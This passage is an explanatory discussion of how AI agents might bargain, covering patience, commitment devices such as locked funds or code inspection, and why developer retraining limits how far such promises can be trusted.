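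It is unclear whether AI systems bargain like this. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues in which two language models bargained under Rubinstein's rules. The models appeared to have "some kind of internal discount factors", but this finding comes from a preliminary analysis of the text they wrote.

AI agents may also be able to commit to a bargaining position more easily than people can. An agent could lock money into a program that pays out only on certain terms, or let the other side inspect its code. If it could prove before the talks began that it would refuse anything less than 90%, the other side would do best to accept 10%, however patient it was. If both sides could do this, speed would matter more than patience, because the first to commit would get the 90%. If both committed to demanding 90% at the same moment, neither would get anything.

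Even imperfect commitment could reduce the advantage of patience, since a reputation for stubbornness can make up for a high discount rate in Abreu and Gul's model. Impatient agents would gain if they could appear stubborn more easily than their opponents.

In trades over time, by contrast, the ability to commit helps the more patient party. In the example based on Lehrer and Pauzner, the impatient partner had to keep some income for ever, because otherwise he would have left. If he could bind himself to stay, he could trade all of his later income for earlier payments. If AI agents could bind themselves in this way, patient agents could buy all the future income of impatient ones, as in Bewley's economy, without needing a court to enforce the deal.

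But an agent's promise is reliable only if nobody can change the agent afterward. Letting the other side inspect the agent's neural network would not prove much, because researchers cannot yet predict from its weights what it will do in every situation. A developer that can retrain the agent can also make it break its promise, so the other side would have to trust the developer too. Money locked into a program is a safer guarantee if neither the agent nor its developer can withdraw it.
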